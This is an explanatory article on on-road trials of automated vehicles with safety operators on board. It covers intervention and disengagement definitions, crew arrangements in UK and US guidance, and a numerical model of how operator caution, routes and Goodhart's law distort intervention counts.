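# On-road testing of automated vehicles with safety operators on board: intervention, safety and the reporting of performance

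## What an on-road trial with safety operators is, and where its aims conflict

In an on-road trial of an automated vehicle, a computer system is tested driving on public roads while trained people on board supervise it, ready to take over. Companies and university groups run such trials while they develop vehicles that they hope will later drive with nobody at the wheel. The system on trial is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from which US regulators take much of their vocabulary, applies the term only to such systems, which excludes cruise control and lane keeping. An ADS is meant to drive only on certain roads, up to a certain speed, in certain weather and at certain hours. These limits, set by its developer, make up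 its operating domain, also called the operational design domain (ODD).

Road driving comes late in development. In the 2023 edition of its *Code of Practice* for trials, the UK government tells developers to begin with bench tests and simulation, move to a closed track or private road, and only then drive among the public. It also warns them against relying on public roads to supply every situation the ADS must handle. (The Department for Transport revised the code in June 2026, mainly to simplify and clarify its requirements for safety drivers.) Public roads do provide long and varied driving, however. Errors that look harmlessly rare in a set of recorded images can add up over hours of traffic. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) report that the software in their test car in Munich misread traffic lights in probably fewer than one video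 frame in a hundred, but a few wrong frames in a row were enough to force a human to take over.

A vehicle under development has undiscovered faults, and other road users have not agreed to take part in testing it. Until the developer has good evidence that the ADS can drive safely on its own in its operating domain, someone has to be on board to handle what it cannot.

The safety operator is a trained person on board whose job is to prevent harm. Other names are safety driver, vehicle operator and mission specialist. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules, this person has to monitor the traffic around the vehicle, the response of its steering and brakes, and the behaviour of the ADS. That is a lot for one person to monitor, and many trials put two people in the car. The primary operator sits at the steering wheel and brakes. The second operator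 watches the system or the road, keeps the log and warns the primary operator. Before the first drive, the developer writes a safety case, which TRL's *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has identified the risks and put controls in place.

Trials with safety operators on board continue even though driverless services now exist. Britain treats the two separately. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) covers vehicles with no safety driver, while "trialling" still means that a person is ready to resume control.

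### One intervention from start to finish

In an invented example, a test car drives 4 kilometres of city streets in eight minutes, on a dry morning and well inside its operating domain. In the third minute, it is travelling at 40 km/h towards a delivery van stopped half in the lane. A man with a trolley steps out from behind the van, 25 metres ahead of the car.

The second operator's screen shows a box around every object the software has detected. There is a box around the van but not the man, and the second operator calls out "pedestrian". The primary operator has also seen him, and has felt that the car is not slowing down.

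Now she has to decide whether to brake or wait for the ADS to do it. At 40 km/h the car covers about 11 metres a second. Moving her foot and building up brake pressure takes perhaps half a second, or 5 to 6 metres, and a hard stop on dry asphalt takes about 8 more. She therefore needs 13 or 14 of her 25 metres. If she waits one second to see whether the ADS will brake, she uses up nearly all of the rest.

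An intervention is anything a safety operator does to override or correct the automated driving system (ADS), such as braking. In most test vehicles, the operator doesn't have to press a special button to intervene. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of cars that a remote driver steers while a safety driver sits on board, describes the usual arrangement, in which the safety driver takes control by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel.

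At that moment the ADS disengages. A disengagement is the end of automated driving, whoever or whatever starts it. The software can also disengage itself when an internal check fails, and *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* points out that test teams often want it to, even for faults that finished software would handle without disengaging. However, Khan, LeMaster and Najm found in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024) that a human driver started 86 percent of disengagements on average in the reports that developers filed in California for 2022 and 2023.

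While the car is stopped, the second operator tags the event. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes one research team's tool for this step. A short survey appears on a tablet as soon as the ADS disengages, and the crew marks the cause as a safety issue or as "intended and safe", with further choices such as an emergency vehicle nearby or an accidental touch of the controls. The vehicle also keeps its own record. The UK code recommends that a recorder log the time of every intervention, along with speed, steering and braking. After the man crosses, the primary operator drives around the van by hand and re-engages the ADS. The roughly 100 metres she drove by hand do not count towards exposure, which is the distance or time driven with the ADS engaged.

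Some days later an analyst classifies the event from the logs. Seegert and colleagues sort disengagements into five classes:

- a critical safety failure, where an accident was highly probable without the intervention
- a precautionary case, where the system misbehaved for a while but would probably have recovered
- a breach of traffic rules with no immediate danger
- a deadlock, where the car has stopped safely and cannot plan a way onward
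- a false positive, where the system was driving safely and legally all along

The classes do not exactly match the terms that matter most for judging a trial. An intervention is safety-critical if a collision or dangerous violation would probably have followed without it. A precautionary intervention is one an operator makes when in doubt, and it may later prove unnecessary. Precautionary interventions include false positives and cases from which the system would have recovered.

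To tell them apart, a developer can run a counterfactual replay, a simulation of what would have happened had the operator done nothing. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used this method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers both real contacts between its vehicles and others and simulated contacts that operators had averted. Suppose that in a replay of the invented drive, the ADS detects the man late, brakes 1.4 seconds after he appeared, and stops between one and two metres short of him. The intervention would then be classed as precautionary. The operator could not have known that, and even if she had waited a full second, she would still have felt no braking.

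Someone also has to choose a cut-off for which replayed disengagements to count. In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, criticises the most convenient choice, which is to report only disengagements that end in a simulated collision. That cut-off leaves out a pedestrian whom the car would have missed by an inch as well as one it would have missed by 20 feet.

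In the sixth minute of the drive, the car enters an empty junction just after the light has turned red. The trial's rules require the primary operator to take over for any red light, but she does not. This is a missed intervention, meaning that the operator acted late or not at all when the trial's rules required her to act. Because there is no disengagement, the log has nothing to classify unless the second operator notes the incident or somebody later searches the recording. The primary operator may have judged the junction safe, or she may have stopped watching closely because the previous forty lights went well. The second possibility is called automation complacency, the poorer monitoring of a person who has come to rely on a system that seldom fails. Better software therefore most likely makes safety drivers worse at stepping in when they are needed, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems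 from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

### Test and demonstration

Testing and demonstration conflict because a test succeeds when it finds failures, and a demonstration succeeds when its audience sees none. For the engineers, the encounter with the van was the most useful event in those eight minutes, since it gave them a late detection with full sensor data and nobody was hurt. If a city councillor had been in the back seat for a demonstration, the same hard stop would have been the worst event of the drive.

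Many trials are both at once, for decent reasons. Authorities have to permit a trial and fire crews have to know where they can cut into the car, but some of these people have never seen an automated vehicle move. TRL, a British transport research company, cites an online briefing from October 2020 as good practice. The software company Oxbotica and Oxfordshire County Council arranged it before the public trials in Oxford of Project Endeavour, a consortium partly funded by government. Oxbotica explained its safety case and emergency plan, and showed a video of the ADS completing a trip around the city, with the safety driver and the engineer at the control system working together.

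Riding in automated vehicles made participants in the Endeavour trials more confident in the vehicles' safety. The share who agreed that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3 to 83.6 percent, according to DG Cities. Participants were already more favourable than the public, of whom only 29.9 percent expected self-driving vehicles to be safer in the project's national survey, and a short ride can tell a passenger very little about failures that occur once in hundreds of kilometres. The change in opinion is still real, and developers have every reason to want it. Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who has worked on such trials, asks in *Trials and tribulations* what the trials really test and what anyone learns from them, and considers them by themselves a poor guide to what cities will look like.

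The two purposes conflict when the team chooses streets, because a test should use the ones where the team expects trouble and a demonstration should avoid them. The two purposes also give the primary operator different reasons to hesitate as the van gets closer.

### The conflict

Outsiders rarely see logs. They see a headline metric, the one figure by which they judge a trial, and for most of the field's history that has been distance per disengagement:

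distance per disengagement = distance driven with the ADS engaged ÷ number of disengagements

The invented drive had one disengagement in about 3.9 kilometres, so it scores 3.9 kilometres per disengagement. If the primary operator had also followed the rule at the red light, there would have been two disengagements and a score of just under 2. If she had not intervened either time, the drive would have had no disengagements and therefore the best score, despite having the least supervision. According to the replay, there would also have been no injury.

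When a safety operator intervenes, the intervention protects people but worsens the headline metric, and the operator who decides whether to intervene often works for the organisation whose performance is being measured.

Koopman argues that competition can discourage safety drivers from intervening even if nobody orders anything unsafe. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will look worse than a rival that tells them to give the car more leeway, and under that pressure people can come to believe that a borderline case was probably fine. His hypothetical example is a driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because nobody is around and the numbers have to look good. The example shows that the incentive exists but doesn't establish that drivers act on it.

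The usual remedy is a safety-priority rule, which requires the operator to take over whenever in doubt, whatever this does to the trial's results. The rule is easy to write, but whether operators follow it depends on what happens to those who take over twenty times a day. Failed supervision can be fatal, as in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle with an operator at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

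Changing the metric only partly resolves this conflict. California, whose yearly disengagement reports made the figure famous, dropped them in its 2026 rules. Developers there now report a takeover only when the test driver steps in because a system failure keeps the ADS from driving reliably. This takes some pressure off cautious operators, but the reports now depend more on whoever decides afterwards whether a takeover was a response to a failure or only a precaution. Like the operator, that person usually works for the developer.

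### Three parties and one figure

The operator has the least to gain from a good intervention count and carries the most responsibility. Under the UK code, the safety driver is responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle at all times, in both manual and automated modes. The trialling organisation authorises and trains safety drivers, and should consider how to measure their performance. The organisation that outsiders judge by the count therefore also selects and assesses the people who produce it. Operators can reasonably want the count kept out of their performance reviews.

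A developer's engineers need disengagements, because each one may point to a fault, but its managers need few disengagements and many kilometres. Waymo (2019) presented its 2018 California rate of 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, half that of the year before, as progress. Developers also need the distance itself, since California's 2026 rules require a developer of light vehicles to log 50,000 test miles before it can move on to the next phase (CCJ, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). Some developers dislike the disengagement rate as well. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, complained that it led companies to test and demonstrate in easier places, and that some of Cruise's own disengagements were a courtesy to other drivers (reported by Jalopnik).

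The audience consists of regulators, city officials, investors, journalists and people who live along the route, and they want one number that shows whether the vehicle is ready and which company is ahead. Officials may also attach consequences to that number. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from San Francisco's county transport authority, would make a company's progress through five stages depend partly on disengagements, alongside other measures such as collision rates. Koopman finds it hard to blame people for reading the figures as a race between companies, since developers are so secretive that little else is available. But this audience never sees the individual events, and nobody could tell from "3.9 kilometres" that there had been a man behind a van, or a red light. A long distance per disengagement may mean a capable ADS, an easy route or an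 operator who waits longer before intervening.

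## What published trial plans require of the crew

Before the first drive of a two-operator trial, the developer has to decide who sits where, who can take the controls and when the crew must stop. Some of these decisions appear in published safety cases, codes of practice and industry guidance, which are the best evidence of how a trial should work.

### Two London crews

TRL wrote two of the most informative safety cases in the autumn of 2019 and published shortened versions of both. TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) covers trials by FiveAI, a British developer of automated driving software, on an 11-kilometre route between Croydon and Bromley with a 30 mph limit. The plan puts two people in the car. The Safety Driver has several ways to override the ADS. A Test Engineer in the front passenger seat monitors the health of the ADS and tells the Safety Driver to disengage it if something is wrong.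 FiveAI had a process for reporting disengagements, but the published version doesn't specify who keeps the log.

TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019) describes a much less demanding drive with a larger crew. The route covers less than a mile of privately owned streets at the Royal Arsenal in Greenwich, with a 5 mph speed limit. The Safety Driver sits at the controls. A Software Engineer in the back monitors the vehicle's systems, partly for signs of a cyber attack. A Steward in the front passenger seat notes every incident and near miss with the time, and the Safety Driver completes the full report at the end of the session. There are also marshals along the route, and an on-site Trial Manager takes charge in an emergency.

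In Greenwich, StreetDrone, which developed the ADS, supplied two of the three people on board, the Safety Driver and the Software Engineer. TRL, which was running the trial, supplied the Steward. Having someone outside the company make the first note of each incident, as the Steward did, makes it harder for a developer to leave out awkward events. The protection is only partial, because StreetDrone's driver completed the full report and TRL wanted the trial to succeed.

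A crew of two is more common in Britain, according to TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*. TRL calls the second person a Test Assistant and expects both people to keep watching the surroundings and the vehicle's displays.

### The guidance in force in 2026

British law requires little beyond a roadworthy, insured vehicle and a person who is ready, able and willing to resume control. A developer needs no permit. The rest of the UK government's code is mostly recommendations, although failure to follow them may count against a company in a liability case. The November 2023 edition advises developers to consider using more than one safety driver and having a back-up driver so that nobody has to work to exhaustion. The Department for Transport's June 2026 revision may have changed these points, so anyone planning a trial now should check it.

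The new edition of PAS 1881, the British specification for trial safety cases, is BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026). It applies to trials in which an operator inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. It requires assurance that the overrides work, both in emergencies and in "proactive takeovers". Even a cautious operator offers no protection if the ADS keeps control when she brakes. A companion guide, BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, covers the operators' responsibilities, skills and training.

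The American counterpart is SAE International's *J3018*, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*. The standards publisher DIN Media still lists the December 2020 edition as current. In that edition, SAE incorporated the content of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) and raised J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice.

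The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing. The primary operator's only responsibility is safety. The second operator helps monitor the systems and the surroundings, and the crew agrees in advance who does what. Either of them must be free to raise any concern, and while the vehicle is moving they should talk only about operating it safely. Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, an undated summary of SAE's guidance, gives two reasons for having a second person. The two can share the workload, with one watching the road while the other enters data, and they can keep each other attentive.

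In July 2026, SAE International introduced an examination to certify test drivers' skills, set out in *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). Until now, employers have largely judged their operators' competence themselves. At the Royal Arsenal, for instance, StreetDrone approved its own drivers. A driver certified as having the skill to take over may still not be paying attention in the third hour of an uneventful shift.

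### Training, hours and attention

The four documents that describe crew rules in most detail compare as follows.

| | Training | Hours | Checks on attention | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreetWise (TRL) | Track and road modules, plus an outside course in advanced driving | Company limit, figure unpublished | Assessments of performance and workload | Driver and engineer decide; protocol can ground the whole fleet |
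| Smart Mobility Living Lab (TRL) | Developer trains drivers on the vehicle and its limits; daily safety briefing | Fatigue policy, figure unpublished | Distraction policy, details unpublished | People on board decide, using predefined criteria |
| Code of practice, 2023 (UK government) | Limits of the system; how control passes between driver and vehicle | Procedures against fatigue, which could include daily limits | A process to monitor awareness and record distraction | Plans to scale down, pause or end a trial after an incident |
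| Best practice, 2019 (Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium) | Classroom, closed course, then supervised road driving | Written maximum; 15-minute break every 2 hours as a baseline | Driver monitoring with live alerts, or regular review of the recordings | Either person may raise a concern; nobody has a stated power to ground the vehicle |

Only the American document gives a figure for breaks, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium says no definitive research exists on how long a test driver's shift should be. It suggests borrowing limits from other jobs. US rules limit airline pilots to eight or nine hours of flight time and train crews to twelve hours of work, which is a wide range, and neither job is much like supervising a car that nearly always drives correctly. The consortium also wants limits to reflect the maturity of the automated driving system, because operators have to stay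 vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. By this reasoning, a developer may need to tighten its rules as the software improves.

The consortium's training programme is the most specific to the job. On a closed course, instructors create faults or situations beyond the system's abilities so that trainees can practise taking over when the vehicle behaves incorrectly. The consortium rules out fault-injection evaluations on public roads. It also wants recruits who like new technology but don't trust it too readily, and who expect the ADS to fail even after a long run of success. Neither operator may use a personal phone while the ADS is driving.

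SAE International adds that novices should ride with experienced testers to learn how to react. The drawback is that in a crew of two, one of the people supervising the vehicle is still learning.

### A lookout or an engineer

The second operator can watch either the road or a screen. StreetWise chose an engineer to watch the screen. Someone who sees the software's view of the street can catch a fault, such as a missing box around a pedestrian or a sensor that has stopped sending data, before it affects the driving. British rules are another reason to give this job to the second operator. The UK government reminds developers that a driver may not look at a display unless it shows information relevant to the journey, such as routing, even while the ADS is driving. A primary operator who studied diagnostic data on the move would risk breaking that rule and would also have to look away from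 the traffic.

The drawback is that the primary operator has to hear and understand an engineer's warning before she can act on it. In the invented drive with the delivery van, she had about one second to spare. If the second operator takes half a second to notice the missing box and another half to call it out, that second has gone before she has understood the call. At the Royal Arsenal's 5 mph, the vehicle would travel just over 2 metres in that second instead of 11. Spoken warnings are useful at low speed or for faults that develop slowly. When a person steps out into a 30 mph street, the crew depends almost entirely on the primary operator to see them and brake without a warning.

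A lookout gives the crew a second person watching the road, but the same delay applies to anything they call out. Nobody is then reading the screen, and the log has to be written after the car stops or recorded automatically. The Royal Arsenal trial avoided choosing between a lookout and a screen reader by carrying a third person, which is expensive and leaves less room for passengers.

The wording of a call also matters. In StreetWise, the engineer tells the driver to disengage, so the driver can act before knowing what is wrong. Calling out "pedestrian" leaves the decision to the driver. An instruction is faster and takes some of the burden off the driver, although it will probably lead to more precautionary interventions. This seems an acceptable trade-off for a trial that puts safety first. The plans largely assume that a second person improves monitoring, but that is a question for experiments.

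### A monitor with a stop button

Some crews have nobody in the driver's seat. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025, it put its monitors in the front passenger seat. A monitor sitting there can't reach the brake pedal, so in practice the main control they can have is a stop button.

When the operator has only an emergency stop, the ADS has to do all the driving, which makes the trial a closer rehearsal for driverless service. An emergency stop also deals with many hazards, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but it is the wrong response when the car is already somewhere it should not be. *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) links to coverage of a video from the Texas service that showed a robotaxi driving in an opposing lane. Stopping there would leave the car facing oncoming traffic, whereas a primary operator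 could have steered out of the lane. In its 2023 code, the UK government accepts operators with only an emergency stop if the trial is away from public roads and the vehicle is limited to 15 mph. On public roads, it expects the operator to be able to take control.

A safety operator needs a stop button that works even when the ADS is wrong about when and where it is safe to stop. The passenger stop button in Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, relies on the ADS to choose a safe moment and place. According to International Business Times' *Tesla Starts Paid Cybercab Rides in Austin* (2026), the car is designed to pull over when it is safe and then connect the rider to support staff. Some Cybercab test cars still had a human monitor in the front passenger seat in September 2026.

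Tesla has since removed most of its monitors. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without them. *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that by early September the company had removed them from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and its fleet had driven a million miles unsupervised. In California, however, every Tesla ride-hailing car still had a human safety driver in December 2026, according to *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (Teslarati, 2026), and the state regulates the service as a chauffeured one.

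### From two people to one, and then to none

Two operators cost roughly twice as much as one, so a developer that can safely supervise each car with one person can test over about twice the distance for the same wages. This matters because rare faults only show up over long distances. A second operator also has less to do as the software matures, since the screen seldom shows anything wrong. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a crew of two only for early-stage testing, which it defines as the stage when a developer first demonstrates a prototype in its real operating environment.

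Better software also makes automation complacency more likely, and an operator left to work alone has no colleague to notice it. Uber had moved from two operators to one before its fatal crash in Tempe. The consortium says driver monitoring may become more important as the technology matures. That only partly addresses the problem, because a camera can detect that an operator has looked away from the road but can't alert her when the software misses a pedestrian.

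Neither the London safety cases nor the consortium's guidance gives a threshold for removing the second person, such as a distance driven without a safety-critical intervention. Both leave the decision to the developer, who pays the wages and so has a financial reason to remove that person. A better plan would state beforehand what evidence is needed and who outside the test team has to agree.

Official conditions for removing the last person from the vehicle are firmer. Under Britain's pilot scheme, an operator must obtain a vehicle special order, a legal exemption from certain rules on how vehicles are built and used. The order can lift the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended with the engine running, for example. Mondaq's *Self-driving vehicles take to the road* explains that the ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver and be protected against cyber threats.

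A developer can move supervision outside the vehicle as a step between having one person on board and having none. TRL derived the duties of a remote operator from those of the Safety Driver and Test Assistant, and divided them into assisting the vehicle and controlling it directly. The UK government expects developers to satisfy themselves that remote control is as safe as having a driver inside, despite delays and lost connections. SAE International left remote test drivers out of J3018 because it judged that too little was known in 2020 to give even preliminary guidance.

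### Who may stop the trial

In both London plans, the people on board decide when to suspend or abort a session. The published versions don't make clear whether one person can do so alone or all of them have to agree. This matters when the driver wants to carry on and the engineer does not. A cautious arrangement would let any one of them stop the drive and require all of them to agree before it resumes.

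The Royal Arsenal crew worked to predefined abort criteria. Such criteria are useful partly because they protect whoever calls a halt, who can cite the rule instead of defending a personal judgement to a manager. The crew also had to pause whenever the vehicle went beyond its operating domain, which TRL defined as the conditions in which the vehicle can drive safely and reliably "without intervention from the Safety Driver". On a strict reading, the crew would have to consider stopping the trial after every intervention. That is sensible engineering, but it could also make an operator hesitate to intervene as a precaution.

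In StreetWise, TRL and the insurer Direct Line also assessed new or changed ADS functions through a staged approval process before the car reached the road. TRL describes itself as an independent safety assessor, although both organisations belonged to the project's consortium. Direct Line's assessment is probably the more convincing of the two, since the insurer would have had to pay for a crash.

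TRL's guidance for trialling organisations recommends a written procedure for what happens after an incident, covering suspension of the trial, investigation and any changes to the risk assessment. It suggests that the procedure also cover near misses, which are events that could have caused injury or damage but did not. Many safety-critical interventions would qualify, so a developer that adopts the suggestion would investigate them as well as count them.

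### Safety first, on paper

Both London safety cases contain the sentence "Safety is the priority", but neither published version turns it into a safety-priority rule. The StreetWise driver must take control for hazards outside the operating domain and, inside it, when the vehicle "fails to perform as expected". An operator could reasonably read the second condition as permission to wait until the failure is obvious. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium comes closer to such a rule by calling for drivers to be trained to take control before a situation becomes unsafe. BSI's inclusion of proactive takeovers also supports early intervention.

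The published London safety cases, the 2023 code and the consortium's guidance contain no rule that keeps operators' intervention counts out of performance reviews or pay. The full safety cases may contain one, but the public can't check. The consortium approves in principle of operators who intervene often, and it wants crews to document every unplanned intervention and share their concerns openly. But its guidance also allows a performance review to lead to remedial training, and doesn't rule out treating frequent interventions as poor performance.

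When TRL and its partners rehearsed emergencies for the Royal Arsenal trial, they learned to check the names and phone numbers in the response documents, because these details are often wrong. TRL now advises developers to train people in the procedures rather than assume they have read the documents. A short rehearsal can uncover a wrong phone number, but it can't establish whether operators take their breaks or keep their eyes on the road through months of driving in which very little happens.

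In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman calls J3018 an excellent starting point but finds it a bit light on measuring whether the safety driver reduces risk. He argues that it seems to assume training will make road testing acceptably safe, and he wants developers to monitor how effective their drivers are. J3018 also leaves out how to collect and keep data on the performance of vehicles and test drivers. A developer can therefore have a trained crew, a sensible break schedule and a rule to take over at every red light, and still not know that the primary operator failed to take over at one in the sixth minute of a drive.

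## What an intervention count can and cannot measure

Nobody can determine the separate effects of the ADS, the route and the operator from an intervention count alone. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much each can change the count.

### The operator's threshold

Suppose the primary operator sees the ADS approaching a situation that it may not handle. Let q be the chance that the ADS will fail to cope, and L the harm if it does. If she waits, the expected harm is q × L. If she takes over, she incurs c, the cost of a needless takeover, such as a hard stop with a lorry close behind. She may also incur k, the penalty she feels for adding an intervention to the record. This could be an awkward talk with a manager, or only her own wish to see the project do well. She takes over when

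q × L > c + k

so her threshold for q is

(c + k) ÷ L

Strictly speaking, she incurs c only if the takeover was unnecessary, so the threshold is (c + k) ÷ (L + c). The difference is negligible when L is much larger than c.

With L = 100, c = 1 and no penalty, she should take over whenever the chance of failure is above 1 percent. She will be right to do so even though most of her interventions will turn out to be unnecessary.

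Now let the car drive 10,000 km and meet 100 doubtful situations:

- 60 in which q is 0.5 percent
- 30 in which q is 5 percent
- 10 in which q is 50 percent

With nobody on board, the ADS would fail 6.8 times on average (0.3 + 1.5 + 5). An operator with k = 0 takes over in the 30 situations with a 5 percent chance of failure and in the 10 riskier ones, which makes 40 interventions, or one every 250 km. She leaves 0.3 expected failures unprevented. An operator with k = 9 has a threshold of 10 percent, so he does not take over in the 5 percent situations. He intervenes 10 times, or once every 1,000 km, and leaves 1.8 expected failures unprevented. With the same vehicle on the same roads, his distance per intervention is four times hers, but he leaves six times as many expected failures unprevented.

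Other changes to the model affect the figure quite differently.

| | Interventions | km per intervention | Expected failures left unprevented | Expected failures with nobody on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious operator (k = 0) | 40 | 250 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Reluctant operator (k = 9) | 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Cautious operator, half as many doubtful situations | 20 | 500 | 0.15 | 3.4 |
| Cautious operator, better ADS (every q halved) | 40 | 250 | 0.15 | 3.4 |

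In the last row, the ADS has become twice as safe but the count hasn't changed, because 2.5 and 25 percent are still above the operator's threshold. This row is the hardest to reconcile with reading the count as a measure of the software. In real traffic q takes every value, so it would drop below 1 percent in some situations and the count would fall a little. That fall could easily be smaller than the one after a change of operator.

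The model also supports the safety-priority rule. If each unprevented failure carries a penalty of 100 and each takeover a penalty of 1, and k is left out because it harms nobody on the road, the cautious operator's drive totals 70 and the reluctant operator's 190. Someone who took over in all 100 situations would total 100. Too much caution therefore adds to the penalty, but much less than reluctance does.

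This comparison assumes that a takeover always works. If one takeover in ten fails, the cautious operator leaves 0.95 expected failures and the reluctant one 2.3, so the risk rises by a factor of about 2.4 instead of six. The model also leaves out time. In traffic, q grows while the operator watches, and an operator who waits until it reaches 10 percent instead of 1 percent starts braking later, with less road left. The reluctant operator's takeovers would therefore probably fail more often than the cautious operator's, which would widen the gap again.

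Needless takeovers are weak evidence that an operator is bad. In the model, an average of 33.5 of the cautious operator's 40 interventions are needless, compared with 5 of the reluctant operator's 10. A manager who ranked the two by the share of takeovers that replay confirmed as necessary would prefer the reluctant one. In the Munich field test, Seegert and colleagues judged 6 of 30 interventions unnecessary, attributed them to a lack of trust in the system, and suggested showing the driver how confident the system is. Better information about q would let an operator make fewer needless takeovers without letting more failures through, whereas pressure to make fewer can only raise the operator's threshold for taking over. The display could still mislead the driver, because software can be confident and wrong. Eight of the Munich disengagements came after the car lost track of an object that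 was still there.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Goodhart's law is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

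*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. A team that adds distance on empty roads is an example of the weak form, since its figure improves but the car is no safer. A higher k is an example of the strong form.

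The figure can mislead even when nobody tries to influence it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on AI, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. One of them, regressional Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation between measure and goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. A city that picks the developer with the longest distance per intervention will tend to pick an easy route and a crew reluctant to intervene, as well as a capable ADS. In another, extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure outside the range in which the correlation held. A falling count very probably means better software when a prototype needs help every few kilometres, but that inference is much weaker once interventions are rare.

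A team that wants a better figure has several options besides a reluctant operator:

- It can choose easier roads and hours. In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, Koopman contrasts a car circling an empty block at 4 a.m. with one crossing all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges in a blizzard.
- It can disengage early, by switching to manual driving before a difficult junction and logging the handover as planned. If the ten 50 percent situations in the model all arise at such junctions, the reluctant operator records no interventions at all.
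- It can narrow the definition. If an intervention counts only when a replay shows that the ADS would have failed, the cautious operator's 40 become 6.5 on average, and 250 km per intervention becomes about 1,540.
- It can rehearse the route, fixing the software after each run until the car handles those streets well. The figure is then accurate for those streets and a poor guide to the next district.

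Most of these practices have legitimate uses. Engineers should fix what goes wrong on a route, and nobody should count the handover at the end of a shift as an intervention. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a team has manipulated its count, and the team itself may not be sure.

Real progress can also make the figure worse. Koopman expects a developer's disengagement rate to go up in the week it starts driving in rain, or after it trains its operators to be more careful. When Waymo presented its falling rate for 2018 as evidence of improvement, it added that new territory and new skills would bring new disengagements, and that these were a good thing. Apple required its test drivers to take over whenever the system met a scenario beyond its proven abilities, according to The Loop's *Apple’s self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* (2019). Under that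 policy the driver doesn't weigh q at all, so Apple would have looked worse than a less cautious rival with identical software. The policy doesn't show that Apple's software was good, however, because a cautious crew can produce a high count with either a good ADS or a bad one.

In the model, the competitive pressure that Koopman describes raises k without anyone ordering it. *Designing a metric to measure robocar safety* attributes the same effect to rules that require teams to report every disengagement.

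### What one operator misses, and what two miss

So far the operators in the model have noticed all 100 situations. Suppose instead that the cautious operator overlooks 10 percent of them. She now makes 36 interventions on average, one every 278 km, so her inattention improves the headline metric even though the expected number of failures she leaves unprevented rises from 0.3 to 0.95. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* counts such missed interventions as false negatives in the disengagement data when luck prevents any harm.

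A second operator should catch some of what the primary operator misses. If each overlooks 10 percent of hazards, and the two sets of misses have nothing to do with each other, both overlook the same hazard in

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent

of cases. Assume also that the second operator's warning always arrives in time, which is generous. Unprevented failures then fall from 0.95 to about 0.37, a large gain in safety. The crew also makes more interventions, about one every 253 km, so by the headline metric the second person has made the trial 9 percent worse.

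Independence is a strong assumption for two people in the same car. Low sun dazzles both of them, a parked van hides the same pedestrian from both, and both have been on shift for the same three hours. Suppose each operator misses 10 percent of hazards, and 30 percent of those misses have a shared cause. Both operators then miss 3 percent of all hazards for shared reasons. Each separately misses another 7 percent, and these misses coincide on about 0.5 percent of hazards (0.07 × 0.07). Together, the crew misses about 3.5 percent of hazards, compared with 1 percent under independence.

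The two operators may also rely on each other. If each relaxes because someone else is watching, and individual miss rates rise to 20 percent, the crew misses 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent when their misses are independent. If 30 percent of each operator's misses share a cause, the crew misses about 8 percent, only slightly better than the 10 percent of one attentive person. With the same share of common causes, the second operator adds no benefit once individual miss rates reach about 24 percent.

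A safety case that simply multiplied the two miss rates would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of having a second person. A developer can't determine from the arithmetic which of these situations applies to its own crews.

### What a clean record allows

A demonstration without a single intervention sounds conclusive. If events occur at random at a steady rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. After n clean kilometres, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below

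3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

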